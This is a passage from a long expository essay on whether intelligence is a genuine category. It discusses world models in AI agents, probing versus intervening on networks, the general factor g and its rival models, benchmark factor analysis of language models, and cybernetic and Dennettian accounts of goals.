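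### What a table of correct choices would contain

The theorem concerns which action the agent takes for each goal and history, not how it chooses that action. A giant table listing the right action for every case would satisfy the assumptions, and the investigator would extract the same probabilities from it. In this sense, the table contains a model of the world. The theorem applies equally to the table and to a robot that plans, so it does not reconcile the performance view with the process view.

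The proof uses only a few of the goals that the assumptions allow, and for the door it needs just eleven first moves. A card that lists "pull" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "push" for *k* from 7 to 10 therefore contains the 70% figure, to within the precision of ten tries. But a robot that stores the number 0.7 and can calculate with it can also work out how many pushes it takes on average to open the door, which is 1/0.7 or about 1.4. The card can't provide that answer unless someone first works out the probability from it.

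As with Levesque's book of sums, no physical table could store an answer for every possible goal. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 different sequences of success and failure, and a goal can accept any set of these sequences, so there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, possible goals for one door and ten pushes. A physical agent that could pursue all of them would have to store the information compactly. Such an agent likely calculates with something like the probability, although nobody has proved that every compact method must do so.

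### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Similarly, a tree's rings contain a record of past droughts that a botanist can read, but the tree does not use that record to control when it grows.

The difference between containing information about the world and using it as a model matters for whether intelligence is a real category. If a system uses one model for many tasks, correcting an error in the model should improve its performance on all of them, and it should be able to handle new tasks that depend on the same facts. We can't predict either result just because the system contains the information.

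Researchers face the same problem when they look inside neural networks. A *probe* is a small program trained to read some quantity, such as the position of a piece on a board, from a network's internal activity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. A better test is to remove or replace that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes, as Feucht and colleagues did when they swapped internal states between sums and questions about months.

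Such tests sometimes find information that barely affects a model's answers. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined models that judge the emotion in a speaker's voice. In ten combinations of model and recordings, replacing the part of the internal state most closely tied to the model's answer changed 2% to 36% more answers than a random replacement did. Replacing other information that a probe could also read changed at most about 2% more.

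A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers tried to steer a model towards a different final answer and succeeded in none of 400 cases. They had planned this as a check on their method, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a more demanding test for world models, in which a single edit to the internal state must set off the whole intended course of events more reliably than random edits do.

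### Predicting planets without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested use differently, by examining how a system applies what it has learned to a new question. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained those ellipses and also let people calculate forces, which Kepler's rules did not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

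They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not met in training. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had organised its predictions around masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, because under Newton's law these determine the force:

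*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The network predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. None of these laws made physical sense; one was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

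The comparison was not quite even, because the comparison program received each planet's mass directly, and a planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass. But the network's further training included two force values from each test system, which is enough in principle to determine the effect of the masses. Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

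Networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had kept enough information about the board to propose legal moves and lost much of the rest.

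This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that pursue goals. By "world model" they mean only a means of predicting the next state, which the orbit network could do very well. Vafa and colleagues also require the system to treat situations alike when the underlying physics is alike, including in new tasks. Excellent performance at one kind of prediction therefore guarantees a world model in the first sense but not in the second. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists further uses of the term, from learned simulators to video generators.

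### Kepler inside the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the network had no indication that neighbouring positions were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not work out distances or forces.

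Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The result then depended on how many past positions a network was given. When it had up to 100 earlier positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it had only the latest two, the pattern reversed. The network with the longer history appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while the other seems to calculate the force at each moment and update the planet's position accordingly.

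The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who selected networks purely by their predictions would therefore discard the Newtonian one, even though it contained the deeper physics. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network would predict well in situations quite unlike its training data, but they did not show this. Their evidence also comes from probes, so strictly it concerns only what the two networks contain.

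### Newer tests

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of their force test to three general-purpose language models from 2025, and the results were mostly poor. The models received ten numbers from each solar system, with no indication that the numbers were forces.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested models on invented laws of nature, which they could not simply recall. In one of its worlds, quantities of every kind decay exponentially. Three leading models had five attempts each to find the law and apply it, and none of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Claude found the law in four of its five attempts. A typical mistake in the later stages was to name the right law but calculate the answer with a formula from ordinary physics.

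Systems built to model their surroundings have similar trouble. According to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), current methods of training networks to predict a compressed description of a scene do not teach them the scene's true dynamics.

GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is evidence for an internal model, since it is hard to see how it could play so efficiently without using what it had learned about each game. But each game has only one goal, and Richens and colleagues' proof applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment. A test closer to the proof's conditions would let an AI system learn a game, then change the goal but not the rules, and count how many extra moves the system needed.

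## One general ability or many specific ones

An AI system that relied on one model of its surroundings for every task would tend to get better or worse at all of them together. Similarly, in 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects with little in common. Later researchers have found this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, in nearly every population and set of mental tests they have examined.

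Suppose two tests correlate at 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If someone beats 84% of people on one test, the best guess is that she beats about 71% on the other. So human mental abilities pass the predictive test that jade failed. But we can't tell from the correlations whether a single ability produces them.

### Spearman's general factor

Spearman thought that every test measures one general ability, *g*, together with something peculiar to that test. With scores measured in standard deviations from the average, his model is:

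score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × *g* + a part specific to test *i*

The number *λᵢ*, called the loading, is the correlation between the test and *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

*rᵢⱼ* = *λᵢ* × *λⱼ*

Nobody can observe *g* directly, so psychologists work backwards from the correlations. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates at 0.56 with an arithmetic test and at 0.48 with a set of puzzles, while arithmetic and puzzles correlate at 0.42. The loading for vocabulary follows:

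*λ*² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so *λ* = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that the factor accounts for, so here *g* accounts for 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

With three tests, there are three correlations and three unknown loadings on *g*, so a good fit proves very little. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model. If the first three loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the fourth is 0.5, the fourth test should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Each way of splitting the four tests into two pairs should then give the same product of correlations: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168. Real data fit this pattern only roughly, partly because two verbal tests usually have more in common than *g* alone implies. Psychologists therefore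 tend to place several broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between *g* and the individual tests.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the evidence for the general factor, *g*. A single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and it helps predict their education, health and performance at work. Different sets of tests yield general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical summary, which few people dispute, from the claim that *g* is a single capacity that causes test scores to correlate, which many people dispute. Spearman suggested that this capacity was "mental energy", and later psychologists have proposed processing speed or a particular brain network.

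### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores do not require a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Nobody has identified these elements, but the model shows that the correlations alone cannot prove that a general ability exists.

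Imagine 10,000 elements. The vocabulary test draws on 6,400 of them (64%), arithmetic on 4,900 (49%) and the puzzles on 3,600 (36%). People differ in how well each element works, and someone who is strong in one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Two tests then correlate only because they share elements. The correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes:

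| Pair of tests | Elements shared | Thomson's model | Spearman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

In general, a test that uses a share *p* of the elements behaves as if it had a loading of √*p*. A fourth test using 25% of the elements would therefore also pass the check with four tests. Factor analysis of these scores could not distinguish the two models.

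About 1,130 elements happen to serve all three tests, but they are no different from the rest, so they are not *g* under another name. The model does not need them to produce the correlations. If ten tests each drew on half the elements, only about ten elements would serve every test, yet each pair of tests would still correlate at 0.5.

A better candidate for *g* is a person's total over all 10,000 elements. That total correlates with vocabulary at exactly 0.8, and once we control for it, the tests no longer correlate with each other. It summarises the elements well, much as a country's total output summarises the output of its farms and factories. But the total itself does not produce performance on any test, and injury or training can change it only by changing particular elements.

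### Mutual help and shared bottlenecks

Thomson's elements never affect one another. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help each other grow, an idea called mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. The researchers adapted their equations from an ecological model of species that benefit from one another's presence. With two abilities, the levels at which growth stops are:

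final vocabulary = its own limit + *m* × final reasoning
final reasoning = its own limit + *m* × final vocabulary

Here *m* measures how much one ability helps the other. If *m* is 1/3, a child whose limits are both 80 reaches 120 in each ability. A child whose limits are 80 for vocabulary and 40 for reasoning reaches 105 and 75, so her weak reasoning has also held back her vocabulary. Even if the two limits are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.6 in this example.

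Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. Each test question requires several processes. Some, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, are needed for a wide range of tests, while others are needed only for verbal or only for spatial ones. Kovacs and Conway add that the widely used processes can be bottlenecks, because strength in other processes does not make up for a failure in these. Suppose someone pays enough attention on half the questions and has the necessary verbal or spatial skill for 90% of them. She then solves about 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of each kind. Perfect attention would double both scores, although she could not answer any of the questions with attention alone.

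All these models can reproduce the correlations, so telling them apart requires evidence about how abilities change. If *g* is a single cause, whatever raises it should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. On Thomson's model, training should raise scores only on tests that share the trained elements. Mutualism implies that a gain in one ability spreads gradually to others, especially while people are still developing. Process overlap implies that relieving a bottleneck raises scores on all the tests where that bottleneck limits performance.

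Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported evidence for mutualism in 2017. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. An unmeasured cause such as better schooling might have produced both effects. In 2015 Stuart Ritchie and colleagues compared the scores of 1,091 Scots at age 11 with their scores at about 70. More education was associated with improvement in particular skills rather than in *g*, which counts against the view that schooling works by raising one underlying ability.

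Several studies have found that mental tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores, as one would expect if a weak shared process acted as a bottleneck and held them back on everything. But people who practise working-memory tasks usually improve at similar tasks and hardly at all in reasoning. Perhaps they learn tricks for the task without enlarging their working memory, in which case the result is more a failure of the training than evidence against the bottleneck theory. Overall, the evidence fits a mixture of shared processes and abilities that strengthen one another at least as well as it fits a single cause, but it does not exclude a common influence such as the general health of the brain.

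### What holds a cluster together

Khalidi's looser account of kinds resembles an earlier one by the philosopher Richard Boyd. Boyd described a kind as a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism. Properties that lack such a mechanism do not form a kind in this sense. A tiger that has lost a leg and was born without stripes is still a tiger, because common ancestry and interbreeding explain why tigers are generally alike.

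Serpico applies this account to intelligence as psychometricians understand it. The properties are people's results on the parts of an IQ test and the cognitive processes behind them, and *g* is the mechanism that should hold them together. An advantage of the account is that it allows two people to have the same low score for different reasons, one because of a head injury and the other because of poor schooling. But if *g* is only a summary of the correlations, no mechanism holds the properties together. This is partly why Serpico sees no need to treat intelligence as a kind, and he expects more from research into particular processes.

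He compares the search for genes for *g* with a search for genes for an animal's speed in escaping predators. Some animals are faster than others, but a biologist would learn more by studying the separate traits that affect speed. He also quotes van der Maas and two colleagues, who draw a comparison with health. Health has no location in the body and no genes of its own, but a particular component of intelligence, such as working memory, might have both.

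These are good reasons not to look for *g* in one part of the brain, but the conclusion about kinds goes too far, because the failure of one candidate for Boyd's mechanism does not show that there is none. Serpico himself notes that the mechanism may involve several causes. If mutualism is right, the way abilities support one another is such a mechanism, and it would hold them together without any underlying *g*.

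The general factor, *g*, concerns differences between people rather than the capacity for thought that they share, so evidence about it bears only indirectly on whether reasoning, remembering and planning belong together in a category that excludes digestion. More direct evidence comes from experiments that improve or damage one of these abilities and measure the others. Henry Molaison, who still reasoned well after losing almost all ability to form lasting memories, shows that at least some of these abilities can survive the loss of others.

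### Scoring machines on ten abilities

The question of whether intelligence is one ability or many also arises for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy psychologists built from more than a century of test results, with general ability (*g*) at the top and many narrow skills at the bottom. The paper adapts human tests in ten areas and gives each area 10% of the total score. It excludes motor skills on the ground that they depend on the quality of a machine's body. Pavese, who puts carpentry on a level with chess, would not accept this distinction.

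Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster and that a good test must also examine what holds it together. One complaint is that equal weights treat slowness as seriously as an inability to remember anything. Another is that a single session cannot distinguish a lasting ability from one that vanishes by the next day. To deal with the first complaint, Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability loads on *g* in people and partly on which abilities depend on which. This table sets an illustrative version of those weights beside the published scores:

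| Area | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 8% |
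| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total with equal weights | 27% | 57% | |

With Reynolds's weights, GPT-5's total rises to 64%, because it did well in the areas that count for more in people. The weight for storing long-term memories falls from 10% to 7%, even though the main example of what equal weights get wrong was a system that remembers nothing. Weights taken from correlations between people can understate how much a system needs an ability. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can form memories, so differences in this ability contribute little to differences in *g*.

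The proposed stability test is more useful. It would measure whether a system's pattern of strengths survives changed conditions, whether the system retains new lessons for up to a week, and whether it corrects its mistakes. Reynolds multiplies the three results and takes the cube root, so one low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 instead of 0.67. A system with no lasting memory would score close to zero.

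Hendrycks and colleagues share much of this concern. They compare intelligence to an engine whose horsepower is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting a system's scores in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits their definition with fixing the areas in advance, so that no system can pass by excelling at a favourable few. But it finds the definition unclear on whether performing when prompted is enough.

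The scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and leading models have since improved greatly, as their results on unfamiliar games show. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, discusses the remaining gaps in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. He forecasts a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had already arrived and OpenAI's president said "I do think we're there", but neither gave a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

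AI models' abilities are still somewhat uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when each had to succeed on every repeated attempt at closely related questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

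### A general factor in machines

An uneven profile of one system's abilities is compatible with a strong general factor, because the factor is based on correlations, which show whether the same systems do better on different tests. GPT-5, for example, scored zero in one of the ten areas but equalled or beat GPT-4 in all of them.

Krakauer treated language models as if they were people taking an IQ test. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Much of this came from newer models being better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after allowing for steady improvement over time. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found about 66% in an earlier study of 591 models.

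This is more than psychologists usually find in people, but it is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because developers train their models on overlapping text and try to raise all the well-known scores at once. Krakauer also reports that the component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among later ones. The drop might mean that models have begun to specialise, but he regards the result as provisional because the later group contained just four models.

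His argument that the general factor conceals specialisation is less convincing. After he subtracts the factor, the five benchmarks correlate negatively on average, at −0.24. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, the remainders after subtracting it must roughly cancel out, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern among particular pairs could still be informative, since advanced mathematics still correlated with advanced science, and simple arithmetic with programming.

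### Realists and pluralists

Researchers often draw opposite conclusions from results like these. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace the disagreement to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single universal process that every intelligent system carries out more or less well, so all such systems could in principle be ranked. Legg and Hutter's measure is an example of this view. Pluralists think intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and surroundings, with no common scale. When larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress in one ability, while pluralists see better performance on the particular benchmarks that developers chose.

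Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled and can walk straight home across featureless ground, but its method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. A realist can say that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, route planning. Pluralists answer that human observers impose that description, and that ants and people face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

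An obvious objection to pluralism is that it makes the word "intelligence" too broad to distinguish some abilities from others. If every strategy that suits the environment it is used in counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that pluralists ask about other properties instead, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to others. That is a workable research programme, but it gives up intelligence as a category. Pluralists could still exclude digestion by counting only cognitive strategies, but the distinction would then depend on the term "cognitive", and they would have to explain what it means.

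Oldenburg and colleagues define realism as two claims, that intelligence exists and that it is one thing, and they note that the first can be true without the second. A property cluster is real without being a single process or supporting a complete ranking. Someone could therefore hold that ants and people can't be placed on a common scale, and also that people's mental abilities support one another in a way that ants' may not.

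*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), by the same three philosophers and computer scientists, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, goes further and recommends measuring generality and dropping the idea of a hidden intelligence that explains it. Their basic measure is a system's expected performance over a range of tasks. They imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on only two of the games, and it fails at polo. Another looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and finds that no single setting suits them. A third trains for good performance in all three and succeeds.

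The story shows that one can measure breadth without explaining it. But Dhar and colleagues describe the successful robot as learning a representation that transfers flexibly between the games. That representation is a shared internal cause, much like the kind they wanted to avoid. Without some such cause, an average score over three games would give no reason to expect success at tennis.

### Physical strength and a pool of resources

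Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, offers a modest defence of the concept of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means roughly that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. Whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. The word "strength" is still useful because different kinds of strength, such as arm strength and grip strength, are correlated enough.

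Alexander thinks the same is true of intelligence. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. The comparison is a little unfair because both hands do the same task, but this makes the correlation between two quite different school subjects more impressive. He also mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, around the 99th percentile. That is remarkable for someone selected only for chess, though not surprising for the best player in the world.

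Strength is a helpful model because nobody thinks a single inner force produces it. Muscles are built alike, and age, hormones and exercise affect all of them. Alexander gives similar explanations for intelligence, including health, education and brain size. He adds that the number of neurons seems to matter a lot across species, but makes an exception for special instincts such as the navigation of migrating birds.

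Correlation alone cannot mark the boundary of the category, though. Good nutrition makes people both taller and cleverer, and height correlates with intelligence test scores, but only at about 0.1 to 0.2, and nobody infers that height is a mental ability. In people, mental abilities stand apart because they predict one another much better than they predict height. This is a difference of degree, as one would expect at the edge of a cluster.

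In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes intelligence as a capacity or resource for solving problems, and denies that it must take the form of a single being. Developers can copy a model millions of times, combine it with others and retrain it on data from everywhere, so the result looks to him more like a pool of resources than a person. Although the title seems to contradict Alexander's view, he could accept all of this, because strength isn't a being either.

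Drexler's other point, that learning and doing can be separated, is harder to fit into the analogy. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. In healthy people the two go together, but developers can train a model, stop its learning and then put it to work. Abilities that occur together in humans may therefore occur separately in machines, and human tests are a poor guide to which ones will still occur together. On Drexler's account, a system can have problem-solving ability without having a will of its own.

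## Goals read off from behaviour

Drexler's pool of resources has no will of its own, but problem-solving is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. Coelho Mollo counts behaviour as intelligent only if it suits goals that the system plausibly has, and Pavese requires skilled behaviour to be goal-directed. Legg and Hutter avoid the issue by having rewards come from the environment. In a wholly physical world, a goal might just be a pattern in what a system does, which an observer could find without looking inside the system. It cannot be an immaterial aim that draws behaviour towards it.

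### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that a general account of purpose grew out of this work. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's outputs and how they relate to its inputs, not its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

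They deny that all machines are purposeful in this sense. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. People can fire a gun at random, and they design roulette wheels to favour no result. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful because it uses *negative feedback*, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next.

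A household thermostat works in the same way:

1. It registers the temperature of the room, say 17 °C.
2. It compares this with its setting of 20 °C and finds an error of 3 °C.
3. It switches the heating on.
4. The heating warms the room, which changes the temperature that the thermostat registers.
5. When the error disappears, it switches the heating off. If someone opens a window, the error returns and the process starts again.

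Many scientists had distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that feedback devices involve no such cause, because present causes have present effects, which in turn act on the causes. Such devices date back at least to the third century BC, when Ktesibios of Alexandria kept the water in his clock at a steady level, much as a float does in a modern toilet tank.

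A torpedo has to steer, so the size of each correction matters. Suppose that its heading is wrong by some angle and that each correction turns it by *k* times that angle. Then:

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error

With *k* = 0.5, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 10, 5 and 2.5. With *k* = 2.5, the error becomes 30 degrees on the other side, then 45 on the first side, then 67.5, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues noticed a similar failure in some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

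If we know that something works by negative feedback, we can predict that it will oscillate when its corrections are too strong, whether it is made of metal or nerve cells. A real category should support inferences like this. But negative feedback systems also include toilet tanks, so the category is much wider than intelligence.

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish between kinds of goal-directed behaviour. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. That would be a difference of degree that an observer could detect from behaviour alone.

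### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought this account made purpose far too common. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that even a motionless object "behaves" on their definition if other things move around it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes two of Taylor's counterexamples: a roulette wheel that tends to stop in one place because someone has added a weight to it, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. Each reaches a definite final condition, so on this account each would have acquired a purpose.

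Taylor also asked where the goal is when someone hunts for a pin and there is no pin in the house. If a purpose is a relation to some object, it is hard to say what she is related to. Nahas finds an earlier answer in the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who compared the search to a lock, and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. This answer seems right, and it doesn't require looking inside the searcher's head. She would stop if she found a pin and carry on if she found a button, and both facts are about her possible outputs.

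In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objects to almost everything in the first paper. They largely accept the weighted wheel. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and a compass needle as examples. They insist that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. Their example is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver.

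The car is a persuasive example because it would turn if the man turned, whereas the stopped clock's hands would be in the same place whatever the date was. Taylor's cases therefore show that reaching a final condition is not enough for purpose, but they are a much weaker objection to the idea that purpose involves correcting errors.

Feedback is still a low standard for purpose. The stomach releases less acid when its contents become acidic enough, so by this standard digestion has purposes too. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, agrees that control systems behave purposefully but denies that being directed at a goal is enough to distinguish purposeful behaviour from other behaviour.

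### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett offered a more demanding test, based on how much an observer gains by attributing a goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer works from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, the observer relies on what the parts are meant to do, as when a driver expects the car to slow down because she has pressed the brake. In the *intentional stance*, the observer credits the system with goals and beliefs and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them.

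*Intentional Systems* applies the physical stance to a chess-playing computer. An observer could in principle predict its next move by tracing the flow of energy through the machine, but this would be pointless. People take the physical stance mainly when something has gone wrong, such as when the computer is not plugged in. An opponent usually assumes that the computer is trying to win and predicts its next move by looking for the best one.

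That assumption rarely picks out a single move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90% of legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, about three remain. This tenfold narrowing reduces the information needed to specify each of the computer's moves by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Dennett answers the possible objection that such goals are convenient fictions by proposing a test for when any pattern is real. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than a full list would take, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a set of rectangles of 900 dots, printed by a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and then added random errors. Listing every dot in a rectangle takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the exceptions describes the rectangle just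 as exactly, and is much shorter if there are few errors.

Patterns can therefore be more or less pronounced. The most efficient code needs a few bits to state the rule, plus about 73 bits for the exceptions if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10% are, and 730 if 25% are. If 50% are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and there is no longer a pattern.

Dennett applies this to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone could in principle arrange about 10^13 cells into a working computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knew the rule could predict everything perfectly, but only by calculating the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised the chess player could instead predict White's next move by working out the best one mentally. This is riskier, because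 the program may play badly or stray cells may disrupt the machine, but it takes far less work.

On this view, unlike the observer view, observers choose which pattern to use, but not whether it is there. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich, which nobody could do by betting on a pattern that was not in the data, so both patterns are real. The choice between them depends on how much calculation each person is willing to do. Similarly, two different attributions of goals to the same system could both be good.

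According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor, who defended the independence of the special sciences, thought that beliefs are real only if an investigator could also find the same pattern, more clearly, among structures in the brain. Dennett answers that an orderly result can come from many small processes, none of which has that order. For example, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents those principles. On Dennett's account, two systems can therefore share a goal without sharing any internal structure, so a shared goal need not reveal a common mechanism.

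### A ball, a thermostat and a chess program

Saying that a ball on a hillside has the goal of reaching the bottom is hardly simpler than describing its physics, and it predicts much less. On a smooth slope, it correctly predicts where the ball will end up, but not how fast it will go. If a ridge blocks the way, the prediction fails, because the ball settles in the hollow behind the ridge instead of going round. Newton's laws and a few measurements of the slope predict the speed, the route and the stop in the hollow.

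The thermostat is a closer case because attributing a goal to it works but is no more economical than describing its switch. We can predict from "it wants the room to be at 20 °C" that the heating will come on after someone opens a window, but "it closes a switch below 20 °C" is just as short and gives the same prediction. The second description also implies that holding a match to the thermostat will turn the heating off, even in a freezing room. To get this from the first, we have to add that the thermostat now believes the room is warm.

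The rule "it tries to give checkmate" describes a good chess program's behaviour in a few words, while an equally accurate account of its circuits would be immense. The rule also applies to positions that nobody has seen before and to programs that run on quite different hardware.

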